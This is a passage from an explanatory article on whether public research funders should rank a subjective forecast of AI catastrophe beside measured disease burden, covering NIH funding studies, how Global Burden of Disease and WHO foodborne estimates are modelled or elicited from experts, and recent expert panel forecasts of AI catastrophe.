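# Measured disease burden and subjective forecasts of AI catastrophe in research funding

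## Disease burden, research budgets and the dispute over AI forecasts

Disease burden is the health a population loses to a cause, usually counted in deaths or disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Governments and research agencies use it to compare problems as different as depression and lung cancer. The figures start from records and surveys of people who have already died or fallen ill. Some people now want funders to compare these problems with AI catastrophe, defined as an AI-caused event of a stated size, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity. No such event has happened, so the comparison would depend on somebody's judgement of how likely it is.

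Suppose a public funding committee has a table that ranks diseases by DALYs. The rows below give US figures for 2019. They come from *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008 and 2019* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021), which matched the burden of 46 diseases with spending by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The last column shows NIH spending per DALY.

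| Disease | DALYs | NIH funding | Funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | $1,443 million | $160 |
| Drug use disorders | 6.1 million | $1,621 million | $265 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 5.0 million | $112 million | $22 |
| Diabetes | 4.5 million | $1,099 million | $245 |
| Lung cancer | 4.2 million | $419 million | $100 |
| Stroke | 3.8 million | $350 million | $90 |
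| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 2.0 million | $2,398 million | $1,200 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.4 million | $3,037 million | $7,300 |

A member of the committee proposes adding a row to the table for AI catastrophe, with expected deaths instead of recorded ones. A colleague objects that the row does not belong there. They disagree about whether a public funder can legitimately use a subjective probability when it divides money among threats to health. The answer depends partly on what the existing rows contain and how much they currently affect funding.

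### What a DALY counts

One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. In *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, Wang (2026) explains that the total for a condition is the years of life lost to early death, measured against a reference life expectancy, plus the years lived with disability. Each year lived with disability counts as a fraction of a lost year, set by a disability weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death.

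Suppose an invented disease kills ten people in one town in one year, all aged 60. The reference table lists 27 remaining years for a person of 60, so the deaths add 10 × 27 = 270 lost years. Another 300 people live with the disease for the whole year at a disability weight of 0.1, which adds 300 × 0.1 = 30 years. The total burden is 300 DALYs. If the ten had died at 80, with 11 years left each, their deaths would have added 110 years instead of 270.

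Ranking diseases by disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) can put a disease that causes relatively few deaths above one that kills hundreds of thousands. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) used North American figures for 2004 in which depression accounts for about 1,000 deaths and 4.6 million DALYs, and ischaemic heart disease for 531,000 deaths and 3.0 million DALYs.

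Most such figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a modelling project run from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports the GBD's 2023 round, which covers 204 countries and territories. The estimates combine counted deaths with a good deal of modelling and some judgement.

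### Burden as one criterion among several

A disease that ranks high in the table is not guaranteed funding. In 1997 NIH published five criteria for setting its priorities: public health needs, the scientific quality of the research, the potential for progress, a diversified portfolio, and support for people, equipment and facilities. Burden is considered under public health needs. The National Academies' *Criteria for Priority Setting*, a chapter of a 1998 review that Congress had requested, lists the indicators NIH thought relevant, including the number of people with a disease, the deaths and disability it causes, its economic and social cost, and the need to act rapidly to control its spread. The last indicator concerns harm a disease may do later, which counts of past deaths do not measure.

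NIH declined to choose one indicator because any single one would leave some diseases underfunded. Ranking by deaths would neglect arthritis and mental illness, while ranking by economic cost would leave little or nothing for sudden infant death syndrome. The 1998 review agreed that all the indicators mattered but criticized NIH for never having described how it combined them.

The current rules give burden no formal weight either. Under the strategy that NIH (2025) adopted for funding rounds from January 2026, its institutes consider fit with the agency's mission, scientific merit, breadth of topics, investigators' career stage, geographic balance and available funds. The announcement mentions health priorities but not disease burden. In Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026), *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding Strategy*, thirteen institute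 directors explained how they would apply the strategy. Only Anthony Letai of the National Cancer Institute explicitly promised to consider "public health needs", along with scientific promise, balance across types of research and the administration's priorities. NIH publishes deaths and prevalence beside its spending on each disease, but its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) states that the agency "does not expressly budget by category".

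Some philosophers want burden to count for more. Philip Kitcher's fair-share principle holds that, tractability aside, each disease should receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. Wang objects that this ignores how badly off each patient is. Back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%, so they would receive almost equal funding under the principle, although a typical person with malaria loses far more health than a typical person with a sore back. The principle also ignores the cost of the research relative to its potential benefit. The same questions would apply to an AI row. However large the number in it, the committee would still have to ask, before funding any research, whether that research would lower the risk and at what cost.

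### How closely NIH money follows burden

Several groups have measured how closely research funding follows disease burden. They regress each disease's funding on its DALYs and report R², the share of the variation in funding that DALYs account for. An R² of 1 would mean that burden predicts funding exactly, and an R² of 0 would mean that it does not help predict funding.

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared NIH's 1996 funding with six measures of burden. Incidence, prevalence and days in hospital were unrelated to funding. Deaths were weakly correlated with it (0.40), and DALYs had the strongest correlation (0.62), explaining about 39% of the variance. The 1998 review had urged NIH to give burden more consideration. When Gillum and colleagues repeated the analysis for 29 conditions with 2006 funding, the share explained by DALYs had fallen to 33%. On average, a disease with twice the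 DALYs of another received 37% more funding, compared with the 100% more it would have received if funding were proportional to burden.

Later studies of the same design found similar results. In *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (2022), Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues found that burden explained 31% of the variance in funding across 38 disease categories in 2017, and Ballreich and colleagues found 29% for their 46 diseases in 2019. In the Ballreich study, NIH spending on a disease in 2008 explained 88% of the variance in 2019 spending, and burden was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the model included past spending.

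Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, found a much weaker relationship between funding and burden. They studied 27 diseases using thirteen years of data between 1994 and 2019. When they excluded HIV/AIDS, DALYs explained between 5% and 23% of the variance in funding, depending on the year. When they included it, the average variance explained across all their measures of burden was below 0.5%.

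The studies cover different years and diseases and use different sources, but most of the gap between their results seems to come from one choice of method. Gillum, Nimgaonkar, Ballreich and their colleagues took logarithms of both funding and DALYs before fitting a line, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentage shares. A log scale measures ratios, so the $2.9 billion that NIH spent on AIDS in 2006 is as far above the median condition's $335 million as $39 million is below it. In plain dollars, AIDS is $2.6 billion above the median and the $39 million condition is about $300 million below it, and AIDS alone accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance in funding. Rerunning the 2006 regression on the untransformed figures that Gillum and colleagues print lowers the share of variance explained by DALYs from 33% to under 1%, or to about 8% without AIDS.

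Both methods are reasonable. The log version is the better test of whether larger burdens tend to attract more money among typical diseases, and they do, modestly. The plain version is closer to what a taxpayer might ask, which is whether the money goes to the diseases that cause the most lost years. Mostly, it does not.

HIV/AIDS and Alzheimer's disease account for much of the mismatch between disease burden and research funding, and both are relevant to the dispute over AI forecasts. Gillum and colleagues suggest that the threat of AIDS spreading, past successes against infections and the heavier toll in poorer countries may justify the HIV/AIDS budget, though they also suspect political influence. Carter and Gevorkian add that HIV research has helped with hepatitis C and cancer. Part of the mismatch may also result from successful research. Nimgaonkar and colleagues note that yearly AIDS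 deaths in the United States fell from 45,000 to 7,000 between 1995 and 2013, and they credit drug development for much of the improvement. When research has lowered a disease's burden, the current burden is a poor guide to what would happen if the research stopped.

Dementia caused 1.8% of US DALYs in both 2008 and 2019, yet its NIH funding, adjusted for inflation, rose from $530 million to $2,398 million. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the increase to a 2016 decision by Congress and doubt that disease burden can justify it. However, the National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) notes that the burden of Alzheimer's is projected to grow, which could warrant more early-stage research now.

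Forecasts of harm may explain some of the exceptions, but not NIH's budget as a whole. Gillum and colleagues also tested funding against projected burden for 2015 and 2030 and found no better fit. A projection for Alzheimer's also starts from a disease that doctors already diagnose in millions of people. The record does rule out the claim that an AI row would disturb a budget that now tracks measured burden.

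Research spending can match disease burden more closely. Chinnery, Bashevoy and colleagues (2018), in *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme research*, examined a British programme that mainly pays for clinical trials. DALYs explained 61% of the variance in its £397 million of spending, although sorting the projects into only 21 broad categories may have hidden some mismatches. They advise funders against aligning money directly with burden, because some diseases have no treatment worth testing and others already get money from rich charities. They recommend using DALYs to screen for neglected areas. An AI row in a burden table would most plausibly serve the same purpose. It could prompt a closer look, but funders would still need separate arguments for the budget.

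### Expected burden

To fill the row, the committee would need the expected burden, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the health loss it would cause. Take an AI catastrophe that kills 820 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and give it a 0.1% chance, a figure picked for the arithmetic and not taken from any forecast:

0.001 × 820,000,000 = 820,000 expected deaths.

That is more than the recorded deaths from any of the 29 conditions in the 2004 North American figures, where ischaemic heart disease leads with 531,000. It is far below the 19.2 million deaths worldwide from cardiovascular disease in 2023, a GBD estimate quoted in *The European Program for Prevention (EPP)*. Neither comparison is fair as it stands, because each disease figure covers a single year, while the product covers the whole world and whatever period the 0.1% refers to. A committee would have to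 settle that period before it could rank anything. Still, people argue about the row because a cause with no recorded deaths could enter the table among the major killers based on a single subjective estimate. If that estimate were ten times too high, the expected deaths would be ten times too high as well.

AI also does not fit neatly among the GBD's causes of death. People killed in an AI catastrophe would die of something specific, perhaps an infection or a war, and the GBD already has categories for those. AI would fit better with the study's 88 risk factors, such as high blood pressure and air pollution, which contribute to deaths that the table lists under other causes.

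The 0.1% in the example is a subjective probability, meaning a person's judgment of how likely an event is, whether or not it is based on an observed frequency. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to support a similar estimate. Ambiguity arises when the available information does not determine a single probability, so that one informed person can defend 0.01% and another 5%. Model uncertainty is the chance that the model or argument behind an estimate is itself wrong, in which case careful arithmetic does not correct the error. Medicine also uses an evidence hierarchy, which ranks kinds of evidence by how much trust they deserve. Trials rank near the top and expert opinion at the bottom, where a forecast of AI catastrophe would seem to belong.

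### The case for each side

The case for leaving out the AI row is that its figure cannot be checked as the others can. Anyone who doubts the figure for stroke can go back to the death certificates and surveys, find the error and press for a correction, and next year's deaths will test the figure again. A probability for an event that has never happened cannot be tested this way, since ten quiet years would look much the same whether the true chance over the decade was 0.1% or a hundredth of that. Yet the imagined loss is so large that this probability determines the rank almost by itself, which gives whoever supplies it influence over the budget. People concerned about other unprecedented disasters could then demand rows on equal terms. Money would be diverted from patients whose illness is on record, and officials could justify this to them only by citing the opinion of certain experts.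 On this view, AI risk may still deserve public money, but the funder should argue for it openly on other grounds, because listing the forecast beside counted deaths makes it look as reliable as they are.

Supporters of the row answer that the committee makes a judgement whether or not it includes an estimate. A blank counts as zero in the ranking, and zero is also a subjective probability, with less support than most. Research can only improve future health, so last year's deaths matter to a funder because they are usually a good forecast of next year's. That inference is safe for stroke, but it always underestimates a new hazard, because the measured burden stays at zero until the event happens, and by then the research is too late. Funders have already accepted similar reasoning for diseases that might spread, and the DALY figures themselves contain modelling and judgement that nobody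 treats as disqualifying. An estimate that gives its range and names the people who made it at least gives critics something to challenge. Supporters can accept that the number is less solid than the one for stroke and still argue that the committee will decide better with a plainly labelled estimate than with an empty cell.

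## How much of a burden figure is measured, modelled or judged

The objection to an AI row assumes that the other rows rest on observation. This is mostly true of stroke deaths in a rich country, where a doctor certifies nearly every death and a registry counts the certificates. Elsewhere, many deaths never reach a registry, and non-fatal illness often leaves no central record. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the GBD, fills in the missing figures with statistical models and, in places, judgement. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2023 round's estimates, which go back to 1990 and cover many countries that register few of their deaths.

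A funder that accepts the estimate for back pain therefore cannot reject the AI forecast merely because it contains judgement. It would need an objection that applies to the forecast but not to the back pain estimate.

### From a death to a cause of death

Burden estimates start with death registration. *Why They Are Different* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2018) compared IHME's methods with those of the World Health Organization (WHO), which has long made its own estimates. For child deaths from diarrhoea and pneumonia, IHME accepted registry data from countries that record over 60% of deaths, while WHO required over 80%. At 60%, two in five deaths are missing. These are unlikely to be a random sample, because people who die far from a hospital are harder to count and probably die of different causes.

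Where death registration is too incomplete, researchers use verbal autopsy. An interviewer asks the family what happened before the death, and a doctor or a computer program infers the cause from the answers. A family can describe a road crash or a death in childbirth well enough, but will struggle to tell malaria from other illnesses that cause a high fever. IHME used all the relevant verbal autopsy studies, while WHO used them only for countries with high mortality and poor registration.

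Even a proper death certificate may name a cause that is of little use. "Heart failure", for example, describes how someone died but not what made the heart fail. Epidemiologists call such entries garbage codes, and IHME reassigns them to diseases that could have led to the death. Suppose a country records 1,000 deaths as heart failure and IHME reassigns 60% of them to ischaemic heart disease. The total for that disease then includes 600 deaths that no doctor attributed to it. If the correct share was 40%, 200 of those deaths were assigned to the wrong disease, and no one could detect the mistake from the country's own records. Yoon and colleagues report that IHME's estimates of child deaths were higher than WHO's because IHME reassigned garbage codes for children of all ages, while WHO did so for a narrower age range.

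Data on deaths by cause are still missing for whole countries and decades, so IHME fills the gaps with an ensemble model. Its researchers fit many candidate models, each of which predicts the death rate from a different combination of covariates. These are background facts, such as income or schooling, that are available for nearly every country. The researchers hold back some of the known death rates, check how well each candidate predicts them, and give the better candidates more weight in the final average. If a country has no usable data on a disease, its death rate is estimated from its covariates and its neighbours.

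Because IHME models diseases separately, its estimates may not add up to total deaths. If the estimates for a country add up to 110,000 deaths but the total is 100,000, IHME scales them all down to match, so a disease estimated at 11,000 deaths ends up with 10,000. An overestimate for one disease therefore lowers the figures for the others.

### From surveys to years of illness

Years lived with disability are harder to estimate because conditions such as back pain have no equivalent of a death certificate. IHME gathers surveys, hospital records and disease registries, which often define the same illness differently, and converts their figures to one reference definition. If surveys that ask about any pain in the past month find twice as many sufferers as surveys using the reference definition, the conversion roughly halves their figures.

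*Mapping morbidity data and identifying data gaps for EU countries* (Hrzic, Wyper and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step. IHME estimates the whole world first, then super-regions, regions and finally countries, and the results at each level constrain those below. In a simplified example, the regional estimate for depression is 6% of adults and a national survey finds 10%. If the model gives the two equal weight, its estimate for the country is 8%. The estimate for a neighbouring country with no survey stays near 6%, whatever the true rate there.

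Turning cases into DALYs also requires disability weights, which are value judgements. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026), the first weights came from a panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries. The panellists rated 22 conditions by choosing how many people with one condition they would trade against people with another, then placed the remaining conditions by analogy. For the 2010 round, IHME switched to surveys in which members of the public compared descriptions of health states. A household survey in Cape Town still produced significantly different weights, and in a study of Indian hospitals, the choice of weights changed the cost-effectiveness ranking of the treatments.

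Disability weights express how bad people think a condition is, so more data on symptoms would not settle which weights are right. A row for AI catastrophe in a burden table would mostly avoid this problem, because its burden would consist of deaths.

### What the uncertainty interval leaves out

IHME has attached an uncertainty interval to each estimate since its 2010 round, as Tichenor and Sridhar (2020) note in *Metric partnerships*. It runs the calculation hundreds of times with slightly different values for the inputs and the model's coefficients, then reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval widens when surveys are small or their results differ, but it cannot reflect a mistake that every run repeats.

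Suppose verbal autopsies throughout a region overcount malaria deaths by a fifth. Every model run uses the same inflated count, so the uncertainty interval surrounds the wrong number. More interviews of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the error. A wrong rule for garbage codes has the same effect, as does a link between income and disease that holds in countries with good data but fails where IHME has to rely on it. Hrzic and colleagues add that converting data to a single definition may leave some bias, and that the GBD's public catalogue of sources doesn't include information about their quality.

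Abdi and colleagues complain that policymakers routinely receive estimates without the interval, so a single figure looks far more exact than the data allow. The data can be very poor. Abdi and colleagues cite a Nigerian analysis that compared maternal health records in clinics with the same information in the digital reporting system and found agreement little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.10, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement.

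### Illness data for 27 EU countries

Hrzic and colleagues examined how much data lies behind the GBD 2023 estimates of non-fatal illness in the European Union, where health records are comparatively good. They took every source on illness in the 27 member states from the GBD's online catalogue and noted which disease, years and ages each one covered.

Each country and disease has a grid of 34 years (1990 to 2023) by 100 single years of age, or 3,400 cells. A cell counts as covered if at least one source has data for it. A survey of back pain among people aged 18 to 64, carried out in five different years, would fill 47 × 5 = 235 cells, or about 7% of the grid. Average coverage varied widely between groups of diseases.

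| Disease group | Cells with at least one source |
|---|---|
| Respiratory infections and tuberculosis | 75.4% |
| Diabetes and kidney diseases | 69.8% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 56.4% |
| Mental disorders | 32.9% |
| Unintentional injuries | 28.1% |
| Musculoskeletal disorders | 15.9% |
| Transport injuries | 11.0% |
| Diseases of the sense organs | 1.2% |

Musculoskeletal disorders, mental disorders and unintentional injuries are the EU's three largest causes of non-fatal health loss. By the GBD's estimate they account for 47.5% of it, but at least two thirds of the cells for each cause are empty. Hrzic and colleagues suggest the cells are empty because the law requires doctors to report many infections, and cancer has well-established registries, but no similar system exists for back pain or depression.

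Coverage also differed by country, from 60.4% in Sweden to 24.1% in Bulgaria, and over time. It rose from 24.9% in 1990 to 63.5% in 2003, then declined steadily from 2011 to about 10% in the early 2020s. IHME moved to more frequent updates during the same decade, so it now publishes new estimates more often from less recent data.

The percentages probably make the estimates look worse than they are. Back pain does not change much from one year to the next, so a survey from 2015 is still a fair guide to 2017, even though the cells for 2017 are empty. IHME has not used all the existing data, which may be why France, Italy and Ireland scored lower than their health systems would suggest. But one poor source is enough to fill a cell. At 10% coverage, an estimate of illness in the EU for 2022 is usually an extrapolation from earlier years or other places.

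The distinction between measured, modelled and judged figures matters most for diseases whose rank depends on disability, such as depression. Almost all of depression's burden figure comes from estimates of how many people have it and from a disability weight. A committee member who accepts that figure has already accepted a number that nobody could verify from death certificates.

### Two counts of malaria deaths

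Estimates of deaths can also diverge widely. For 2010, WHO put the number of people killed by malaria at 655,000, and IHME put it at 1.24 million, nearly twice as many. IHME's 2013 round gave 855,000. Some of that drop may be real, since the newer figure may describe a later year, but Yoon and colleagues complain that IHME did not comment on the change. They also report that WHO asked IHME how it had processed its data and learned that IHME could not share the methods.

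WHO and IHME also clashed over tuberculosis, maternal mortality and the causes of child deaths. Tichenor and Sridhar recount that the editor of *The Lancet* called the conflict "a Cold War". In 2018 the two bodies agreed to produce a single set of estimates, and both said that estimates "are no replacement for data from strong surveillance systems". A single set is more convenient for a funder, but it adds no data and removes the second estimate that had shown how uncertain the malaria figure was.

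A twofold disagreement is large when a committee is ranking diseases, but small compared with the 500-fold difference between a 0.01% and a 5% chance of AI catastrophe.

### Expert judgement in WHO's foodborne disease figures

WHO's estimate of illness and death from contaminated food explicitly includes judgement, because WHO asked experts for numbers and used them in the calculation. Norovirus, for instance, spreads through food, water and contact with other people, and a patient's record rarely shows which route was responsible. Studies that trace the source exist for only a few hazards and countries. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) reports that WHO's advisers commissioned a review of possible methods, which identified expert elicitation as the only feasible way to get comparable figures for rich and poor regions.

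*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes the first round, in which 72 experts judged 19 hazards, from salmonella to lead, across 14 groups of countries. For each hazard, they estimated the percentage of cases that came from food, water, animals, other people and so on, and gave a range around each estimate.

Some of the pooled answers were fairly definite, while others were very uncertain. In the European countries with the lowest mortality, food's estimated share of *Campylobacter* infections was 76%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 93%. For salmonella in the high-mortality countries of South-East Asia, the central estimate was 54%, with an interval from 0% to 85%. WHO multiplied these shares by the number of cases. If salmonella killed 10,000 people a year in those countries, food would account for 5,400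 of the deaths, with an interval from 0 to 8,500.

### Cooke's classical model

WHO weighted the experts' answers using the classical model, a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke that weights experts by their performance on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, and the experts do not. For example, the experts had to estimate the rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections that the EU would report for 2012, and the largest fall in the share of child deaths due to diarrhoea in any African country. They answered by telephone, without looking anything up.

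For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. A 5th percentile of 30 means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 30. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall into these bins about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

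The calibration score is based on how far the actual counts depart from that pattern. If *s* is the share of true answers in a bin and *p* is the share the expert's percentiles imply, the departure is twice the number of questions multiplied by the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a departure at least that large by chance. Statisticians approximate this probability with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts.

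| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

Anna's counts match the expected ones exactly, so the departure is zero and she scores 1. Carla's shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is

2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751,

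and multiplying by 40 gives 30.0. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 700,000 attempts. Carla claimed 90% confidence in her ranges, and the truth fell outside them 12 times out of 20. Her ranges were much too narrow.

Ben also missed more often than he should have, six times instead of two, but his score is still above 0.05, the conventional level for rejecting a hypothesis. Twenty questions are enough to detect gross overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence. The WHO experts in the first round answered only ten to twelve questions in each set.

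An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get no weight. Suppose Anna's information score is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.6. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 0.80 and 0.17, so Anna gets 83% of the weight and Ben 17%, although his ranges are more informative. Carla would get practically nothing however narrow her ranges were. The rule also discourages bluffing, because in the long run experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe.

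### How well the WHO experts did

The experts did badly individually. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016), only 4 of the 72 experts (about 6%) reached a calibration score of 0.05, compared with 29% in other studies that used the method. Aspinall and colleagues suggest as reasons that none of the experts had taken part in an elicitation before and that the organisers could not meet them in person. The experts who gave the narrowest ranges also tended to be the least accurate, which is a reason not to weight experts by how sure they sound.

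The panels did much better than their members. Simply averaging the experts' probabilities brought calibration up to an acceptable level. If five overconfident experts each give a narrow range in a different place, their average covers all five places and is more likely to include the truth. The averages were also less precise, with the mean information score falling from 1.56 for individuals to about 0.5 for panels. Cooke's weights raised it to 1.14 with only a modest loss of accuracy. They beat simple averaging on the combined score in 69% of the 112 distinct panels, compared with 97% in earlier studies.

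This result calls for caution for two reasons. Aspinall and colleagues used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, because a test on fresh questions was not feasible. The seed questions also concerned recorded quantities such as food imports and child mortality, so the panels' good calibration on them is indirect evidence about their answers on the routes of infection.

### The 2026 foodborne estimates

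WHO has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, report 1,463 assessments from 146 experts, covering 29 hazards in 17 groups of countries. If fewer than four experts were available for a hazard in an area, WHO added judgements from neighbouring or economically similar areas, much as IHME does where surveys are missing.

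WHO's specialist task forces then reviewed the results and rejected some of them. The experts' answers on the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* were inconsistent with its life cycle, so the reviewers substituted older expert judgements from the 2016 and 2017 reports on the first WHO elicitation. The answers on the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* conflicted with empirical data, so the reviewers used a systematic review instead. The reviewers caught errors that good performance on seed questions had not prevented, at least where they could check the answers against biology or data.

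The two rounds offer a rough test of whether different experts reach similar answers. For *Campylobacter*, food's estimated share ranged from 51% to 76% across areas in the first round and from 45% to 71% in the second. National studies based on data also find that most infections come from food. The estimates for enterotoxigenic *E. coli*, a common cause of diarrhoea, agreed less closely, with the range widening from 33–43% to 29–79%. WHO regrouped countries between the rounds, which may explain part of the change.

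Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues published the resulting estimates in June 2026 in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*. They attribute 866 million illnesses, 1.52 million deaths and 57.1 million DALYs in 2021 to 42 hazards in food, a burden they consider similar to that of tuberculosis, HIV or malaria. Their interval for deaths runs from 783,000 to 2.51 million.

Much of the total combines modelling with judgement. For lead, WHO started from IHME's modelled estimates of heart disease and intellectual disability due to lead, and the experts estimated how much of the exposure came from food. For diarrhoea outside the richest countries, WHO took the number of cases from the GBD, modelled how many each germ had caused, and again had the experts estimate the share due to food.

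WHO first estimated that foodborne disease caused 420,000 deaths in 2010. The new estimate is 3.6 times as high, yet Lake and colleagues find that the burden fell between 2000 and 2021. The increase therefore reflects changes in the estimate, including a longer list of hazards. The 2010 estimate covered 31 hazards and left out lead and inorganic arsenic, which are now among the three hazards with the most DALYs. WHO had acknowledged that the first estimate was too low, but an uncertainty interval could account only for the hazards it included.

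The foodborne disease estimates are a useful precedent for supporters of an AI row, because a funder that ranks foodborne disease beside malaria already relies on numbers that experts supplied where data did not exist. The precedent is limited, however, because WHO's experts were dividing up illnesses that had already happened, and their shares had to add up to 100%. Even if they were wrong about salmonella, they could not attribute more salmonella deaths to food than salmonella causes in total. Recorded deaths set no such ceiling on a probability of AI catastrophe. Whether anyone could meaningfully score AI forecasters with seed questions is a separate question.

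### Whether the figures can be checked

Defenders of burden figures can accept all this and still object to the AI row. Their best argument is that modelled figures can be corrected. IHME can withhold known death rates from its models and check how well the models predict them. When a country improves its registry or runs a new survey, the results will show whether the old estimate was right.

Burden estimates do get corrected. The GBD's 2023 round drew on 24,025 sources, up from 22,223 in the previous round. Bhutta (2025) reports in *Global Burden of Disease 2023* that the new results suggest earlier rounds may have overestimated deaths among Africans over 50. Outsiders can find mistakes too. Bhutta points out that the estimated burden of child growth failure is several times lower in Yemen and Sudan than in Somalia and Ethiopia, which does not fit other international figures on undernutrition.

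The reply is strong for some figures and weaker for others. Testing models on hidden data mainly shows how they perform in countries that have data. It gives much less assurance about a country that has none, where the estimate depends most on the model. Later counts may also be slow to arrive. Bhutta notes that the United States has stopped supporting the demographic and health surveys, and many poor countries depend on surveys because their routine records are incomplete. Disability weights cannot be checked against later counts.

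Even so, money and effort could close most of the gaps. Kyrgyzstan, with a GDP of about $1,200 per person, maintains a complete national birth registry. If Bulgaria's health ministry doubted the GBD's figure for back pain, it could commission a survey and have a better figure within a few years. An opponent of the AI row can fairly argue that no survey can check the figure for AI catastrophe, provided they admit that some of the existing rows have never been checked that way either. Supporters need another way to test the people who supply the probability, starting with how those people arrived at it.

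## What forecasters say about AI catastrophe, and how they were asked

Several groups have asked experts and skilled forecasters for the kind of probability that the committee's AI row would need. For 2100, the group medians run from 0.12% to 20%. Those two groups answered the same question in the same project, so the gap reflects real disagreement about AI. Other gaps between published figures arise because the organisers counted different events as catastrophes, recruited different people and worded their questions differently. A committee that picked a figure without checking these differences could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

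### LEAP's forecasts from 2026

The most recent forecasts with a threshold based only on deaths come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, according to the project's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 1,400 members of the US public. It words most questions so that it can score the answers later, which gives panellists a reason to answer carefully.

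The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of the survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, within five years. Panellists answered once for a world with slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and once for a world with rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the expert medians.

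| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act.

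They also disagreed about which deaths to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and assigned about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe in which it plays no part. A funder could therefore count the same expected deaths twice. If AI helps someone design a pathogen, for example, the deaths could appear in both the AI row and a row for pandemics.

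The institute also asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The same panel's forecasts can therefore support a headline of 62% or 1%, depending on the threshold. The smaller event is likelier but would add little to a burden table. If it killed exactly 50 people, a 62% chance would add 31 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of losing 820 million people would add 8.2 million.

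### A share of votes reported as a probability

To get a single figure for 2030, the committee would have to decide how likely rapid progress is. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The first LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the 23% was the forecast share of panellists who would choose "rapid", not the probability of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

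A blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her best prediction of the vote is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%,

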